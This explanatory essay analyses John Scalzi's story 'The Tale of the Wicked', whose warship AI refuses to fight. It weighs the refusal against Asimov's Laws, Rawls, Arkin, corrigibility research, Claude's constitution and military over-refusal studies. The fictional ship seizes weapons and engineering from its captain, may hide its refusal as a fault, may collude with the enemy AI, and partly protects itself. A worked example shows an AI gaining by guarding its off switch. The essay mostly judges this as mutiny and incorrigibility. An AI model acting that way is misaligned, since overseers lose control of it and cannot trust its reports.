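# John Scalzi's "The Tale of the Wicked": a warship AI that refuses to fight

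## The story and its publication

"The Tale of the Wicked" is a science fiction story by the American writer John Scalzi, first published in 2009. It is set during a war between the human Confederation and an alien species, the Tarin. A human warship called the Wicked has spent a week or more hunting a Tarin cruiser, the Manifold Destiny. When the captain finally orders the attack, the ship's computer, which has become self-aware, refuses to let the crew fight. It has adopted the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov created for the robots in his fiction, and it puts the lives of the people aboard ahead of destroying the enemy.

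Scalzi is best known for his novels. His first, *Old Man's War*, won him the John W. Campbell Award for Best New Writer, and *Redshirts* won the 2013 Hugo Award for Best Novel, according to his biography on Barnes & Noble's page for *The Tale of the Wicked*. His blog, Whatever, has earned him two more Hugos.

Subterranean Press' page for *The Tale of the Wicked* lists the ebook at 24 pages, and the actor Wil Wheaton (2017), in a blog post of the same name, told readers they could finish it in under an hour. Subterranean sells it as a short story, but most bibliographies class it as a novelette, which in the science fiction awards means a story of between 7,500 and 17,500 words.

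### Publication

Space opera is science fiction about starships, interstellar wars and adventure on a very large scale. The term is more than eighty years old, and Gary K. Wolfe (2024), reviewing *New Adventures in Space Opera*, edited by Jonathan Strahan, remarks that some people still consider the genre a mistake. Wolfe traces its revival in the 2000s through a 2003 special issue of the trade magazine *Locus* on what people then called the New Space Opera, and through the anthologies that followed. Gardner Dozois and Strahan edited two of them, *The New Space Opera* (2007) and *The New Space Opera 2* (2009).

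"The Tale of the Wicked" came out in *The New Space Opera 2*, which Eos, an imprint of HarperCollins, published at the end of June 2009. Goodreads lists it on page 465, as the seventeenth of nineteen stories. All nineteen were new. Robert E. Waters, reviewing the anthology for Tangent Online, is pleased that Dozois and Strahan did not reuse any writers from their first volume. The anthology won the Locus Award in its category the following year. Scalzi's story is about the Three Laws, a subject Dozois knew from two decades of editing *Asimov's Science Fiction*.

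The separate ebook followed on 25 January 2012. Apple Books lists Subterranean Press as the publisher and the price as 99 cents, the same price Wheaton paid five years later. Subterranean later included the story in a bundle of a dozen Scalzi titles whose proceeds went to a local fencing charity, according to *Scalzi Book Bundle Raises Money For Nonprofit Group* on the fan news site File 770.

The story also exists in audio. Author Wars' entry for *The Tale of the Wicked* lists a 2013 Blackstone Audio edition of the whole 2009 anthology, and a Goodreads reader names Kevin Kenerly as the narrator of Scalzi's contribution. When a commenter asked Wheaton in 2017 where to find a recording, he answered that he did not think there was one.

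Three more anthologies have reprinted the story. The first was *Twenty-First Century Science Fiction*, which Tor published in the United States and Robinson in Britain in 2013. David G. Hartwell and Patrick Nielsen Hayden edited the book, which contains close to 250,000 words by writers who had emerged since 2000. They also included a second story from *The New Space Opera 2*, Peter Watts's "The Island", according to the contents listed on Worlds Without End.

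In 2018 the story was reprinted in a more political anthology, *Resist: Tales from a Future Worth Fighting Against*, edited by Hugh Howey, Gary Whitta and Christie Yant and published by Broad Reach Publishing. Big Sky Library's entry for the book lists Scalzi's story among its contents. Gizmodo Australia gave the book's common themes as "rebellion, resistance and revolution", and quoted Whitta on how closely they fitted the moment. The story is a slightly odd fit for those themes, since the warship that refuses to fire is resisting its own captain. But its inclusion suggests that the editors saw the refusal as an act of resistance, though another reader might have seen a malfunction.

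*Shapers of Worlds* (Shadowpaw Press, 2020) has no such theme. Its editor, Edward Willett, describes it as a Kickstarter project that gathers eighteen stories by guests from the first year of his podcast, The Worldshapers. Scalzi was one of those guests.

### Asimov's Three Laws

Asimov first set out the Laws in full in "Runaround", a story published in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction* and collected in *I, Robot* in 1950. In his fiction, the Laws are an engineering standard that manufacturers build into every robot's brain, and the robots have no choice about it.

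The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

The order of the Laws determines what a robot must do when they conflict. If its owner tells it to walk into a furnace, the robot has to go, because obedience outranks survival. If the owner tells it to push a neighbour into the furnace, it has to refuse, because human safety outranks obedience. If the neighbour has already fallen in, the robot has to try to pull him out, even when the owner tells it to stay where it is. This last duty comes from the clause about inaction, which is the demanding part of the First Law because a robot cannot satisfy it simply by doing no harm itself.

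Asimov based his plots on cases where the Three Laws of Robotics break down. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury circles a pool of selenium because a casually worded order draws it forward while an unusually strong instinct for self-preservation drives it back. It stops circling only when a man puts himself in danger and the First Law overrides everything else.

Scalzi changes the premise in one important way, because nobody seems to have built the Laws into the Wicked. On Goodreads, a reader called Jamie describes an AI that develops consciousness on its own and then decides to adopt the Laws. Another reader, Al Lock, sees the story as exploring what would happen if artificial intelligence discovered them for itself. The Laws are therefore closer to a conviction the ship holds than to a specification it was given. They also cover only human beings, and the crew of the Manifold Destiny are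 not human.

### The plot

Two reviewers together describe most of the plot. Lesa, who runs the blog Lesa's Book Critiques, gives the fuller account but deliberately leaves out the ending. Waters, who also covers eighteen other stories, gives this one a short paragraph. This report's account of the ending relies only on readers' comments on Goodreads, few of them longer than a couple of sentences.

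Captain Michael Obwije commands the Wicked for the Confederation Armed Forces. He is the only person in the story these reviewers name. When the story opens, he has been playing cat and mouse with a Tarin battle cruiser for a week, according to Lesa, though other readers say it has been longer. Only Waters names the cruiser, Manifold Destiny, a pun on "manifest destiny", the nineteenth-century slogan for American westward expansion. Dr. T Loves Books, a Goodreads reader, adds that each ship is the most advanced in its fleet.

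Both ships are nearly out of power. They travel by "jumps", which in space opera are usually sudden leaps across distances too great for ordinary flight, and every jump uses power. Lesa writes that the Wicked analysed data from the Tarin ship and worked out that there was enough power left for a single jump. Tim, a Goodreads reader writing in 2023, says that this was true of both ships. The captain therefore goes into his last attack relying on an estimate from the Wicked, which is about to stop him. No reviewer suggests that the estimate was false.

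Readers differ on how Obwije means to use his remaining power. Lesa writes that he orders the crew to prepare for one more jump and an attack, which sounds as if the chase will use all of it. Dr. T Loves Books, on Goodreads, writes that the Wicked has barely enough energy to destroy the enemy and then jump home. Unai, a third reader there, writes in Spanish that after days of pursuit both ships were in such a state that both would very probably be destroyed. A quick victory would get everyone home in Dr. T's account, but in Unai's, continuing the fight is likely to kill the people on both sides, and a computer that cared about its crew would hardly need a subtle argument for stopping.

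Obwije wants to destroy the cruiser he has been chasing. According to Lesa, he is determined to do it himself and does not want another captain to do it. If Lesa is right, he could perhaps have left the cruiser for someone else instead of attacking, and some of the urgency comes from Obwije himself.

He gives the order, but the computers do not respond. According to Lesa, somebody else has control of weapons and engineering. Tim's comment on Goodreads mentions only the weapons and places the failure a little later, after the Wicked has followed the Tarin ship through its jump. The loss of engineering, which only Lesa reports, matters because it might prevent the crew from leaving, while the loss of weapons alone would not.

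Tim writes that the crew search for the cause with frantic inspections and a good deal of deduction before concluding that the Wicked has stepped in to stop the fighting. Waters describes the humans trying to find a way round the weapons lock-down while debating Asimov's Laws, but does not say how far they get with either.

The refusal stems from a recent refit that gave the Wicked a new "brain", as Waters puts it. Lesa calls this brain adaptive and says it can keep both crew and ship alive. Nobody appears to have planned for it to wake up, and Dr. T Loves Books, on Goodreads, draws the moral that a thing can happen without anyone intending it. Once awake, the ship adopts the Three Laws and decides, in Lesa's summary, that its crew matters more than destroying the enemy. In Waters's version, it decides that the battle is bad for itself, its crew and the alien ship. None of these accounts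 quotes the ship, so it is hard to tell how much of its reasoning it explains to the captain and how much the crew has to infer.

Neither Lesa nor Waters mentions a mind aboard the other ship, the Manifold Destiny, but several readers on Goodreads write as though there were one. Kate, who posted two weeks after the ebook came out, sums up the story as ship-board AIs "conspiring to prevent the death of their crew & their own destruction". Tim wonders where the humans, the aliens and the "sentient ships" will go next, and Heidi Ward finds "those AIs" tricksy. Three people independently using the plural is decent evidence that the Tarin computer takes part in the refusal, and the word "conspiring" suggests that the two machines planned it together. The Wicked had been analysing data from its quarry, which may be how they made contact, but no reader says so. Nor does anyone say whether the Tarin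 computer had woken by itself or been persuaded by the Wicked.

Two very brief comments describe the outcome. Becca, in 2014, writes that "eventually peace happens". Daniel Erickson, in 2025, heads his comment "Peace in our time" and ends it by announcing that the war is over. Together they suggest that the whole war ends, not just this duel, which fits the "implications for the entire Confederation" promised in the blurb on Subterranean Press's page. But they are thin evidence for how the story ends. Becca's "eventually" could cover almost anything between the ships' refusal to fight and the peace, such as negotiation, an ultimatum from the ships, or similar refusals elsewhere in the two fleets.

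Both crews seem to survive. Kate describes their survival as the purpose of the conspiracy, and no commenter reports a death on either side. Readers differ over how finished the story feels. Kate praises it on Goodreads for having a proper beginning, middle and end, while Tim wanted to know what happens after the last page. Nobody mentions what becomes of Obwije or whether he gets his weapons back.

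## Why the ship disobeys

A navy would want a ship's computer to keep the crew alive so that they can win battles. In Lesa's summary, the Wicked's new computer reverses this priority and puts the crew ahead of the mission. Its designers may well have given it a concern for the crew, but it came up with that ranking itself.

That is enough to make the Wicked an agent, something that acts on its own aims even against orders. Lesa counts the ship among the characters who grow and change. In *Opera or string quartet?*, a review of the 2009 anthology, Geoffrey Dow calls the story a take on "emergent intelligence", meaning a mind that arises from a complex system without anyone designing it. One Goodreads reader wrote in 2020 of "the development of conscience" in an AI. The reader may have meant "consciousness", but "conscience" fits the story better, because consciousness alone would not stop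 a warship from firing. A newly conscious Wicked might have wanted the kill as badly as its captain did.

### Laws the ship chose

One of Asimov's robots usually breaks down if it breaks the First Law. It can wonder what the Laws require of it, but it can't seriously consider giving them up, because they are built into its brain. The Wicked apparently had a choice. On Goodreads, Becca calls its adoption of the Laws a badly timed decision, while Al Lock says the ship "discovered" them. If the Laws are there to discover, like a theorem, any sufficiently intelligent ship should arrive at them, but if the Wicked adopted them, it could have picked something else, and another ship might. "Adopted" seems the better word because, in Waters's account, the story debates the Laws as Asimov's, which suggests that the ship found them in old fiction and liked them.

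The Second Law, which requires obedience, added nothing, because a ship's computer already does what the captain tells it. The Third Law, which requires self-preservation, probably added little, since looking after the ship was already part of the job. Only the First Law and its place above the other two were new, so a code written to keep robots safe and obedient made this ship less obedient than before.

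The crew also lost two assurances that Asimov's characters have. An adopted rule lasts only as long as the ship goes on believing in it. And the ship has to decide for itself what the words mean, where Asimov's robots often get their definitions from their makers. (This isn't always an improvement. In his novel *Robots and Empire*, the people of the planet Solaria have taught their robots that only someone with a Solarian accent is human, and the robots attack everybody else with a clear conscience.)

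Does choosing a rule make the Wicked a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does? A sceptic will ask why it chose that rule. Perhaps the refit had already disposed it to protect the crew, and the First Law was the best statement of that disposition it could find. In that case, the choice was indirectly the engineers'. Or perhaps it compared several codes and found this one the most convincing. But then it must have had a standard for judging them, and the sceptic will ask where that came from.

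This regress has no natural end, and it is just as much a problem for people. The philosopher Galen Strawson has used a version of it to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything, because what we choose depends on what we are already like. Anyone who rejects that conclusion, and thinks a soldier raised by pacifists can still refuse to shoot for moral reasons, should not hold the Wicked to a higher standard. The more useful test for both is whether they can apply the rule to a case nobody prepared them for, and follow it even when doing so is inconvenient.

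The Tarin are such a case, because designers who wanted a warship to protect its crew had no reason to make it care about the enemy's crew. If the Wicked spared the Tarin for their own sake, it applied the rule more broadly than its makers' purposes can explain, and the case for calling it a moral agent is fairly good. If it was only protecting its own people, the sceptic's account of the refit explains nearly everything it did. Whether the ship is a moral agent therefore depends heavily on whom it counts as human.

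### The order to fire

Lesa's account suggests that the ship is concerned only with the people inside it. In Waters's account, it also weighs the good of the alien vessel.

On the narrow reading, "human" means only the crew of the Wicked. When Obwije orders an attack, the First Law's ban on injuring a human being doesn't stop the ship from destroying the Tarin cruiser, because the Tarin don't count as human. But the First Law also forbids letting humans come to harm through inaction. If going into battle would let the crew come to harm in this way, the ship must refuse the order. Otherwise, the Second Law requires it to fire.

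On this reading, the ship's reason for disobeying depends on the risk to the crew, and readers of the story disagree about how large that risk is. The Wicked has to refuse if the odds that Unai gives are right. But if Dr. T Loves Books is right that it could win and still get home, the danger is modest and the ship has a weak excuse for disobeying.

Refusing to fight can also endanger the crew. A ship that cares only about its crew should refuse when attacking is more likely to get them killed than refusing. But a warship that locks its own weapons in front of an enemy battle cruiser makes its crew's death very likely, perhaps more likely than if it attacked. In that case, the First Law would forbid the lock-down.

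The other ship's behavior rescues the argument. Kat Hooper, reviewing *The New Space Opera 2* for the website Fantasy Literature, writes that both vessels suddenly stop taking orders from their captains, which supports the Goodreads readers who wrote of several AIs. If the Manifold Destiny won't fire either, *q* drops close to zero and the Wicked can disarm with little risk. But the Wicked would have to know this in advance, or at least have good reason to expect it, so the conspiracy that Kate described on Goodreads looks more like a requirement than a flourish.

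The narrow reading has another problem. Staying in port is nearly always safer than fighting, so a ship that refused whenever *p* exceeded *q* would never go to war. Asimov had noticed this problem in "Little Lost Robot", where scientists have to work briefly near radiation at doses they can tolerate, and their robots keep rushing in to pull them out. The manufacturer responds by building a few robots without the clause about inaction, which causes worse trouble. The Wicked presumably tolerates some danger, since it took part in a chase lasting a week or more. Either it woke up late, or the last attack crossed a line that the chase had not.

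If "human" covers all persons, including the Tarin, the argument is much shorter. The captain has ordered the ship to destroy a vessel with people aboard, and the First Law, which forbids injuring them, overrides the order. The Wicked would have to refuse even if it were certain to win without any harm to its crew.

The risk to the crew gives the ship a second reason to refuse, though this reading doesn't depend on it. That risk could also have made the decision harder. If the Tarin had been about to fire and shooting first had been the only way to save the crew, people would have been harmed whatever the ship did. The Laws don't rank one human above another, so they could not have settled the choice. Here again the other computer's refusal helps, because it spares the Wicked from having to make that choice.

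The weakness of the wide reading is that Asimov wrote "human being", and a Tarin isn't one. One defence is that the reasons for not killing people have little to do with their species, and that a machine, which is not human either, might see this sooner than its crew would. That defence has some merit, but a crew that had trusted the Laws as written would have good reason to feel cheated by a ship that redefined "human being".

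In *The Naked Sun*, Asimov's detective works out that a warship could get past the First Law if it had a robot brain and no crew, and was left to assume that other ships were empty too. It would then attack them without knowing that it was killing people. The Wicked could hardly have made that mistake about the Manifold Destiny, because it carried a crew of its own and had studied data from the ship it was chasing for days.

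### The enemy who gets away

The most literal reading is a third one, on which "human" means every member of the human species, and it causes the ship the most trouble. Dr. T says the cruiser is the enemy's best ship. If the Wicked lets it go, it may refuel and kill a great many humans who were never aboard the Wicked. On this reading the First Law doesn't protect the Tarin, and its clause about inaction forbids the Wicked to let those humans be killed. Unless the attack was close to suicidal, the law seems to require the ship to fire.

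The ship could reply, with some justification, that the deaths in front of it are likely and the later ones are guesses. A robot that had to prevent every harm it could imagine would never finish. But the later deaths are more than a remote possibility here. An enemy battle cruiser is built to kill humans, and a week of pursuit suggests that Obwije's side took the danger seriously.

The wide reading gives a better answer. If the Tarin count as persons, firing means killing some persons now to protect others later, which the Laws neither clearly allow nor clearly forbid. The same Law bans both injuring and standing by, and Asimov gave neither ban priority. The objection therefore no longer shows that the ship must fire, but the ship still has no positive argument for holding back.

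The Wicked's best defence comes from the events of the story. A cruiser that has stopped obeying its captain is little threat to anyone, so the Wicked does not return a working weapon to the enemy by sparing it. If the war then ends, as Becca and Daniel Erickson indicate on Goodreads, the refusal prevented far more harm than a victory would have.

How much credit the ship deserves for this depends on what it knew. If the two machines planned their refusal to stop the war, the Wicked was obeying the clause about inaction more thoroughly than its captain was. If the ship didn't expect peace, it seriously risked other people's lives and was lucky. Even a good plan relied on the Tarin crew failing to regain control of their weapons. Obwije's crew were trying to get around their own lockdown at the time, and the Tarin had every reason to do the same.

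### The added law

Hooper also writes that Scalzi "adds another law" to Asimov's three, but she doesn't say what it is. Durval Menezes, on Goodreads, mentions "a new twist" in the Laws without describing it, probably to avoid spoiling the story. Lesa, Waters and Dow refer only to Asimov's Laws. The content of the extra law is therefore conjecture, and Hooper may have been writing loosely, since she gives the story three sentences in a round-up of nineteen.

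An obvious candidate is the law that Asimov himself added. In *Robots and Empire*, two robots reason their way to the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the First and forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. As in the Wicked's case, the machines arrive at it without an engineer. It would also meet the objection about future victims, provided that ending the war was better for humanity than winning the duel. But it fits badly with Lesa's summary, because a ship under the Zeroth Law has to be willing to sacrifice its crew for humanity, and Lesa was struck by how highly the Wicked valued its crew.

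A law that also protected other intelligent beings would fit better. It would explain why Waters's list includes the alien ship, and the Wicked would not have to stretch the word "human" to cover the Tarin. Another possibility is a duty to pass the Laws on to other machines. That would explain how two computers on opposite sides refused at the same moment, and how a quarrel aboard one ship could affect the whole Confederation. It would also be the most alarming of the three for a navy, because a captain could no longer treat a disobedient computer as a fault in a single ship.

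### Principle or survival

The battle endangered the Wicked as well as the people involved, and Waters and Kate both count the ship's own survival among its reasons for stopping the fight. A computer that wanted only to survive could have locked the same weapons and, if it had read some Asimov, cited the same Laws.

Asimov's Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself, never excuses disobedience. A frightened ship that wanted to look principled would therefore have to cite the First Law and talk about its crew.

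Telling the ship's motives apart would require a case where they conflict. Suppose Obwije had moved his crew safely to another vessel and ordered the empty Wicked to attack alone. A ship that protected only its crew would have no reason to refuse. A ship that counted the Tarin as persons would still refuse, but so would one that feared its own destruction. Ordering the ship to sacrifice itself in a rescue would separate those two, because only the fearful ship would refuse. No reviewer reports a test of either kind.

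The ship's concern for the alien vessel is weaker evidence of principle than it first appears. Two selfish machines would also want a truce, because each survives if neither fires.

A better reply concerns the fuel. If Dr. T is right, the Wicked could have destroyed its enemy and jumped home. That was safer than disarming and trusting a Tarin computer to do the same, so a ship that cared only about itself or its crew would have had little reason to refuse. The refusal makes more sense if the Wicked also cared about the Tarin. But if Unai is right, the attack would probably have destroyed both ships, and fear, loyalty to the crew or respect for all persons would each have been enough to make the Wicked refuse.

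## Conscientious refusal or mutiny

A gunner who will not fire has refused an order. If he also locks the rest of the crew out of the turret, he has taken the decision away from his captain, and a navy would call that mutiny. By that standard, the Wicked may be a mutineer even if it had excellent reasons for sparing the Manifold Destiny.

### Rawls on refusal

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defines conscientious refusal as "noncompliance with a more or less direct legal injunction ...". The refuser declines on grounds of conscience, and the authorities know that he has declined. Rawls's examples include the early Christians who would not perform pagan rites, and a soldier who disobeys an order he thinks manifestly contrary to the moral law of war. When people hide their disobedience, as some did when they broke the fugitive slave laws, Rawls calls it conscientious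 evasion.

Rawls distinguishes conscientious refusal from civil disobedience, which is a public, nonviolent and political breach of the law, usually aimed at changing a law or policy. Civil disobedience appeals to a sense of justice that the majority already shares. A conscientious refuser doesn't have to persuade anyone, and his principles may be religious or otherwise unfamiliar to the people around him. In clear cases he can also skip the legal channels, because a soldier need not carry out an inherently evil command while he waits for an appeal to higher authority. *Conscientious refusal* (2015), an entry in a Cambridge reference work on Rawls, adds that a refuser need not be seeking reform. People who helped escaped slaves wanted to free those particular slaves, whether or not doing so brought abolition closer.

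Rawls's discussion suggests four questions about the Wicked: whether it acts on principle, whether it says so openly, whether it accepts the consequences, and whether it only withholds its own help or also stops others from acting. Rawls requires accepting the legal consequences for civil disobedience but not for conscientious refusal. His reason applies to both, though. It is hard to convince other people that one's disobedience is sincere, and accepting the consequences helps.

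### The ship's conduct

The ship's refusal meets Rawls's requirement of principle reasonably well. He lets a refuser take his principles from almost anywhere, and a code from old science fiction is not obviously worse than the alternatives. Justifying the refusal is harder. Rawls's soldier may disobey if he reasonably believes that the order plainly violates the principles governing the conduct of war, and an order to attack an enemy battle cruiser in wartime does not. Unless the Confederation's war is itself unjust, the Wicked is closer to a pacifist than to a soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners. Rawls respects pacifists but thinks they are wrong about just wars, and he prefers a "discriminating conscientious refusal" to fight in particular wars. In the ship's defence, a human pacifist can usually object before joining the military, but the Wicked was already a warship when it became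 conscious.

It is doubtful that the Wicked refused openly. The crew apparently had to work out that the ship was responsible. A refusal disguised as a breakdown is evasion in Rawls's terms, at least until the ship admits to it. If the Wicked also planned the stand-off with the Tarin computer, it did so without its captain's knowledge, and a sailor who secretly arranged a truce with the enemy would face a worse charge than disobedience.

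The Wicked can't be jailed, so the closest it could come to accepting punishment would be to let the Confederation's engineers examine its new brain afterwards and remove it if they saw fit. No reviewer mentions such an offer. The ship keeps control of the weapons while the crew tries to regain it, which suggests it is unwilling to accept punishment, though a ship could sensibly resist until the danger had passed and then submit.

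It is hard to argue that the Wicked merely withheld its help, because by Lesa's account it took control of engineering as well as the weapons. It could have declined to aim the guns or calculate the jump and left the crew to do these by hand. If the crew had any manual controls and the ship disabled them, it went beyond refusing.

The Three Laws turn the ship's conscientious refusal into mutiny whenever someone else can carry out the order. Rawls's soldier is protecting himself from becoming "the agent of grave injustice and evil to another", and he achieves that as soon as he puts down his rifle, even if the man beside him picks it up. But the First Law also forbids allowing harm through inaction, so a ship that believes the attack will kill people it must protect has to stop its crew from firing by hand.

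### For and against the ship

The best argument for the Wicked is that it is itself the weapon, so it can't step away as a human gunner can from his gun. If the missiles can't be fired unless the ship's computer tracks the target and releases them, then refusing to help disables the weapons, and it would be unfair to condemn the ship for how its builders wired it. Taking control of engineering is harder to excuse this way. Still, a captain with working engines and no weapons could take his crew into the enemy's range unarmed, or try to ram.

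Lives were also at stake, and there was no time for an appeal. Nobody could undo a wrong attack, but Obwije might get another chance at the cruiser if the ship was wrong to hold fire. Lacuna's *The Right to Object in War* cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who argues that human soldiers who refuse to take part in unjust fighting can even benefit their own country, because the precedent may deter its leaders from starting other unjust wars. This argument supports the Wicked's refusal only if the war or the attack was unjust.

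The case against the ship is that the crew had no way to check its judgement. They depended on it for their picture of the battle, including the estimate of how much power was left. It had only recently received its new brain and had no record of good moral decisions. Worse, it had been studying data from the Tarin ship for days, and a persuasive argument against shooting would be a very effective way for an enemy to disarm it. The crew would have had trouble telling whether the ship had developed a conscience or the Tarin had hacked it.

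The crew also couldn't overrule the ship. A captain can replace a gunner who refuses to fire, so one sailor's ethical mistake rarely decides a battle, but a mistake by the Wicked would have decided this one for everyone aboard. The lockout was therefore mutiny in the ordinary sense, unless the crew had no controls of their own for the ship to take, though the ship could still have been acting on conscience, and even been right.

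### Arkin's robot that declines orders

In the year Scalzi's story appeared, engineers were designing weapons that could refuse to fire. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues asked whether a lethal autonomous machine has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order. They answered with "an unequivocal yes" in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009). They reasoned that human soldiers, too, must obey only lawful orders.

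Their robot's conscience is a list of constraints. Those from the laws of war forbid certain attacks absolutely, while those from the mission's rules of engagement oblige the robot to attack certain targets. It may fire only when an obligation applies and no prohibition does. One of their two test scenarios re-created a 2006 case in which enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The fighters were legitimate targets, but the laws of war protected the cemetery, and the software correctly warned the user that the robot must not fire there. The other scenario drew on footage of an Apache helicopter whose pilot is told to kill a wounded man.

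Arkin and colleagues let humans override the robot. A single operator can immediately stop it from firing, without any explanation. Making it fire against its constraints requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. The operator must first read and check off each rule he is about to break, and the system reports the override to higher authorities. The designers took the idea of an override from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who allows leaders to break the laws of war only in the face of imminent catastrophe. Even with these safeguards, the override to fire worried them, and they suggested that it might be wise to leave it out altogether, so that the machine "can only err on the side of not firing".

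So locked weapons alone would not have shocked Arkin, since Obwije couldn't have forced a shot in the strictest version of his design either. But Arkin's team wanted humans to write the rules, inspect them and accept responsibility for them before the mission, and ruled out changing them through learning during it. The Wicked has an adaptive brain and adopted its own code on active service. Arkin's rules would also probably have obliged it to attack, since an enemy cruiser is clearly a military target. The ship's wish to survive would have counted for little, because Arkin and colleagues thought a robot should value civilian lives above its own existence and would not need to plead self-defence.

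A machine like this may not refuse anything in Rawls's sense. In a chapter on military robots, Arkin himself explains that to a roboticist, autonomy just means delegating decisions to a machine that a human has programmed in advance. Philosophers have in mind moral agency and free will, which he thought machines would not have for quite some time, if ever. On that view, the conscience behind a refusal belongs to the people who wrote the machine's constraints.

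### Why good intentions are not enough

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider machines that do have aims of their own. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it. At a minimum, it must tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off, must not deceive or manipulate them, should repair broken safety measures or at least report the fault, and must preserve their ability to correct it in future.

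Their worry applies even to a machine without malice. A machine will usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps pursuing it, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. This is true even when the machine knows that its makers intended a different goal, because it judges any correction by the goal it already has. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that is built to maximise people's inner satisfaction and concludes that it should drug them. It would resist being switched off because drugging people serves the goal it was given.

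Suppose the Wicked assigns a value of 100 to carrying out its plan to protect everyone and 0 to being shut down, and the crew has an even chance of reaching the off switch. If the ship leaves the switch alone, it can expect 50. If it guards the switch, it loses 10 but makes shutdown impossible, so it gets 90. The ship therefore guards the switch, whether or not its plan is a good one.

The obvious remedy is to reward the ship for shutting down, but the size of the reward matters. With a reward of 20, the ship still does better by guarding the switch. With a reward of 150, it would rather be off, and might behave alarmingly to frighten the crew into switching it off. Soares and colleagues tried to set the reward so that the machine would be indifferent between shutting down and staying on. This failed as well, because such a machine wouldn't accept even a slight inconvenience to ensure that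 the new systems it built could also be shut down. They concluded that the problem was wide open.

Researchers have made progress since. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that the system pursuing it accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps safety separate from task performance and proves that the higher-ranked safety terms take precedence. The second approach is a ranked code like Asimov's, but with accepting correction near the top.

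Refusing to fire would not by itself make the Wicked incorrigible, since Soares and colleagues ask a machine to accept correction, not to obey every order. If the ship had refused the attack and told the crew how to disconnect its new brain, it would have met most of their conditions. Instead, the crew had to look for a way around the lock-down. If the ship was working against the crew, it failed the most basic condition, and if it let them think the weapons were broken, it also failed the condition about deception. The plan apparently turned out well, but that would not reassure Soares and colleagues, because a ship with a terrible plan would have protected its off switch in the same way.

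The ship has one partial excuse. Soares and colleagues concede that shutting a machine down instantly in the middle of a task can endanger people nearby, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accordingly ties the duty to shut down to particular circumstances. Switching off a warship's computer within range of an enemy might well be an exception, which could justify a delay but hardly seizing the controls.

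### The objector in Claude's constitution

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has tried to allow for both refusal and correction. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and priorities that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic doesn't want blind obedience. Claude may disagree strongly, and may decline to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, "like a conscientious objector". But it may not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape to resist its legitimate overseers, and it should let them stop or pause it.

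This is nearly the same line that separates Rawls's refuser from a mutineer. The constitution also treats openness much as Rawls does. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a passage under which Claude should be transparent that it isn't helping but may keep its reasons to itself. The Wicked could have met this requirement by telling the bridge in one sentence that it was refusing.

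Askell and colleagues also leave out the duty to prevent harm, the part of Asimov's code that caused the ship so much difficulty. Claude's absolute prohibitions limit only what Claude does. For instance, it must never help with a biological attack, but the prohibition doesn't require it to prevent one, and it can always comply by refusing. Askell and colleagues admit that this has ugly implications in some cases and accept them for the sake of predictability. A ship built on this model could refuse to fire on the Tarin without having to stop its crew from doing so.

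The constitution would count several other things against the Wicked. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a surgeon who should turn down an operation beforehand and not walk out halfway through, whereas the ship stopped at the climax of a long chase. They warn that Claude may lack context, may be the target of deliberate deception, and may talk itself into something drastic through a series of plausible steps, and all of this applies to a newly awakened computer in contact with the enemy. They also forbid it to collude with other AIs in undermining human control. (They wrote the document for Anthropic's general-access models, and say that some specialised ones don't fully fit it, so a military system might need different rules.)

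Askell and colleagues side with the ship in one respect. They fear that AI could do the work of soldiers and so remove a check on tyrants, who have always needed soldiers willing to follow orders. They want Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. A warship that one computer can run has far fewer sailors who might refuse an order. But Obwije was a lawful commander attacking an enemy warship. He was not seizing power, though the ship arguably was.

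Askell and colleagues' argument for putting oversight first is a wager. Letting humans stop an AI usually does little harm if its values are good, and may prevent a disaster if they are bad. If its values are good but humans can't stop it, things may turn out fine, but its makers were lucky. The Wicked belongs in this last group if its values were as good as its admirers think. Deferring would have done more than a little harm to the Tarin crew, however, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they may come to regret restraining a trustworthy machine.

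A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that developers who give a system complicated goals can no longer treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning sign. Obwije's crew would have had this problem. Dead controls on a ship that is only supposed to obey mean that something is wrong, but a ship that is allowed a conscience may be refusing for a good reason. The crew would have to work out which was true while an enemy cruiser was nearby.

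### How often language models refuse

Today's language models also turn down military requests, and two papers from 2026 measured how often. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulations. One question asks what limits apply to a strike likely to kill 15 civilians. The answer is that the harm must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and the attackers must take feasible precautions. A response counted as a refusal if it didn't choose one of the three options. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions, and several never refused.

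*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports far higher refusal rates. Veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote the main set of test questions, which the researchers put to 31 public models and three military ones. The highest rate of outright refusal was 98.2%. Rates of deflection, where a model avoids the question without openly declining, ranged from zero to 21.3%.

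Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. Johns and colleagues asked about rules and removed violent content by hand, while the veterans' set represents what soldiers might want to know. The models tended to balk at questions about violence, terrorism and military technology. The choice of models may also matter, since those Johns and colleagues tested are all older than the leading systems of late 2026.

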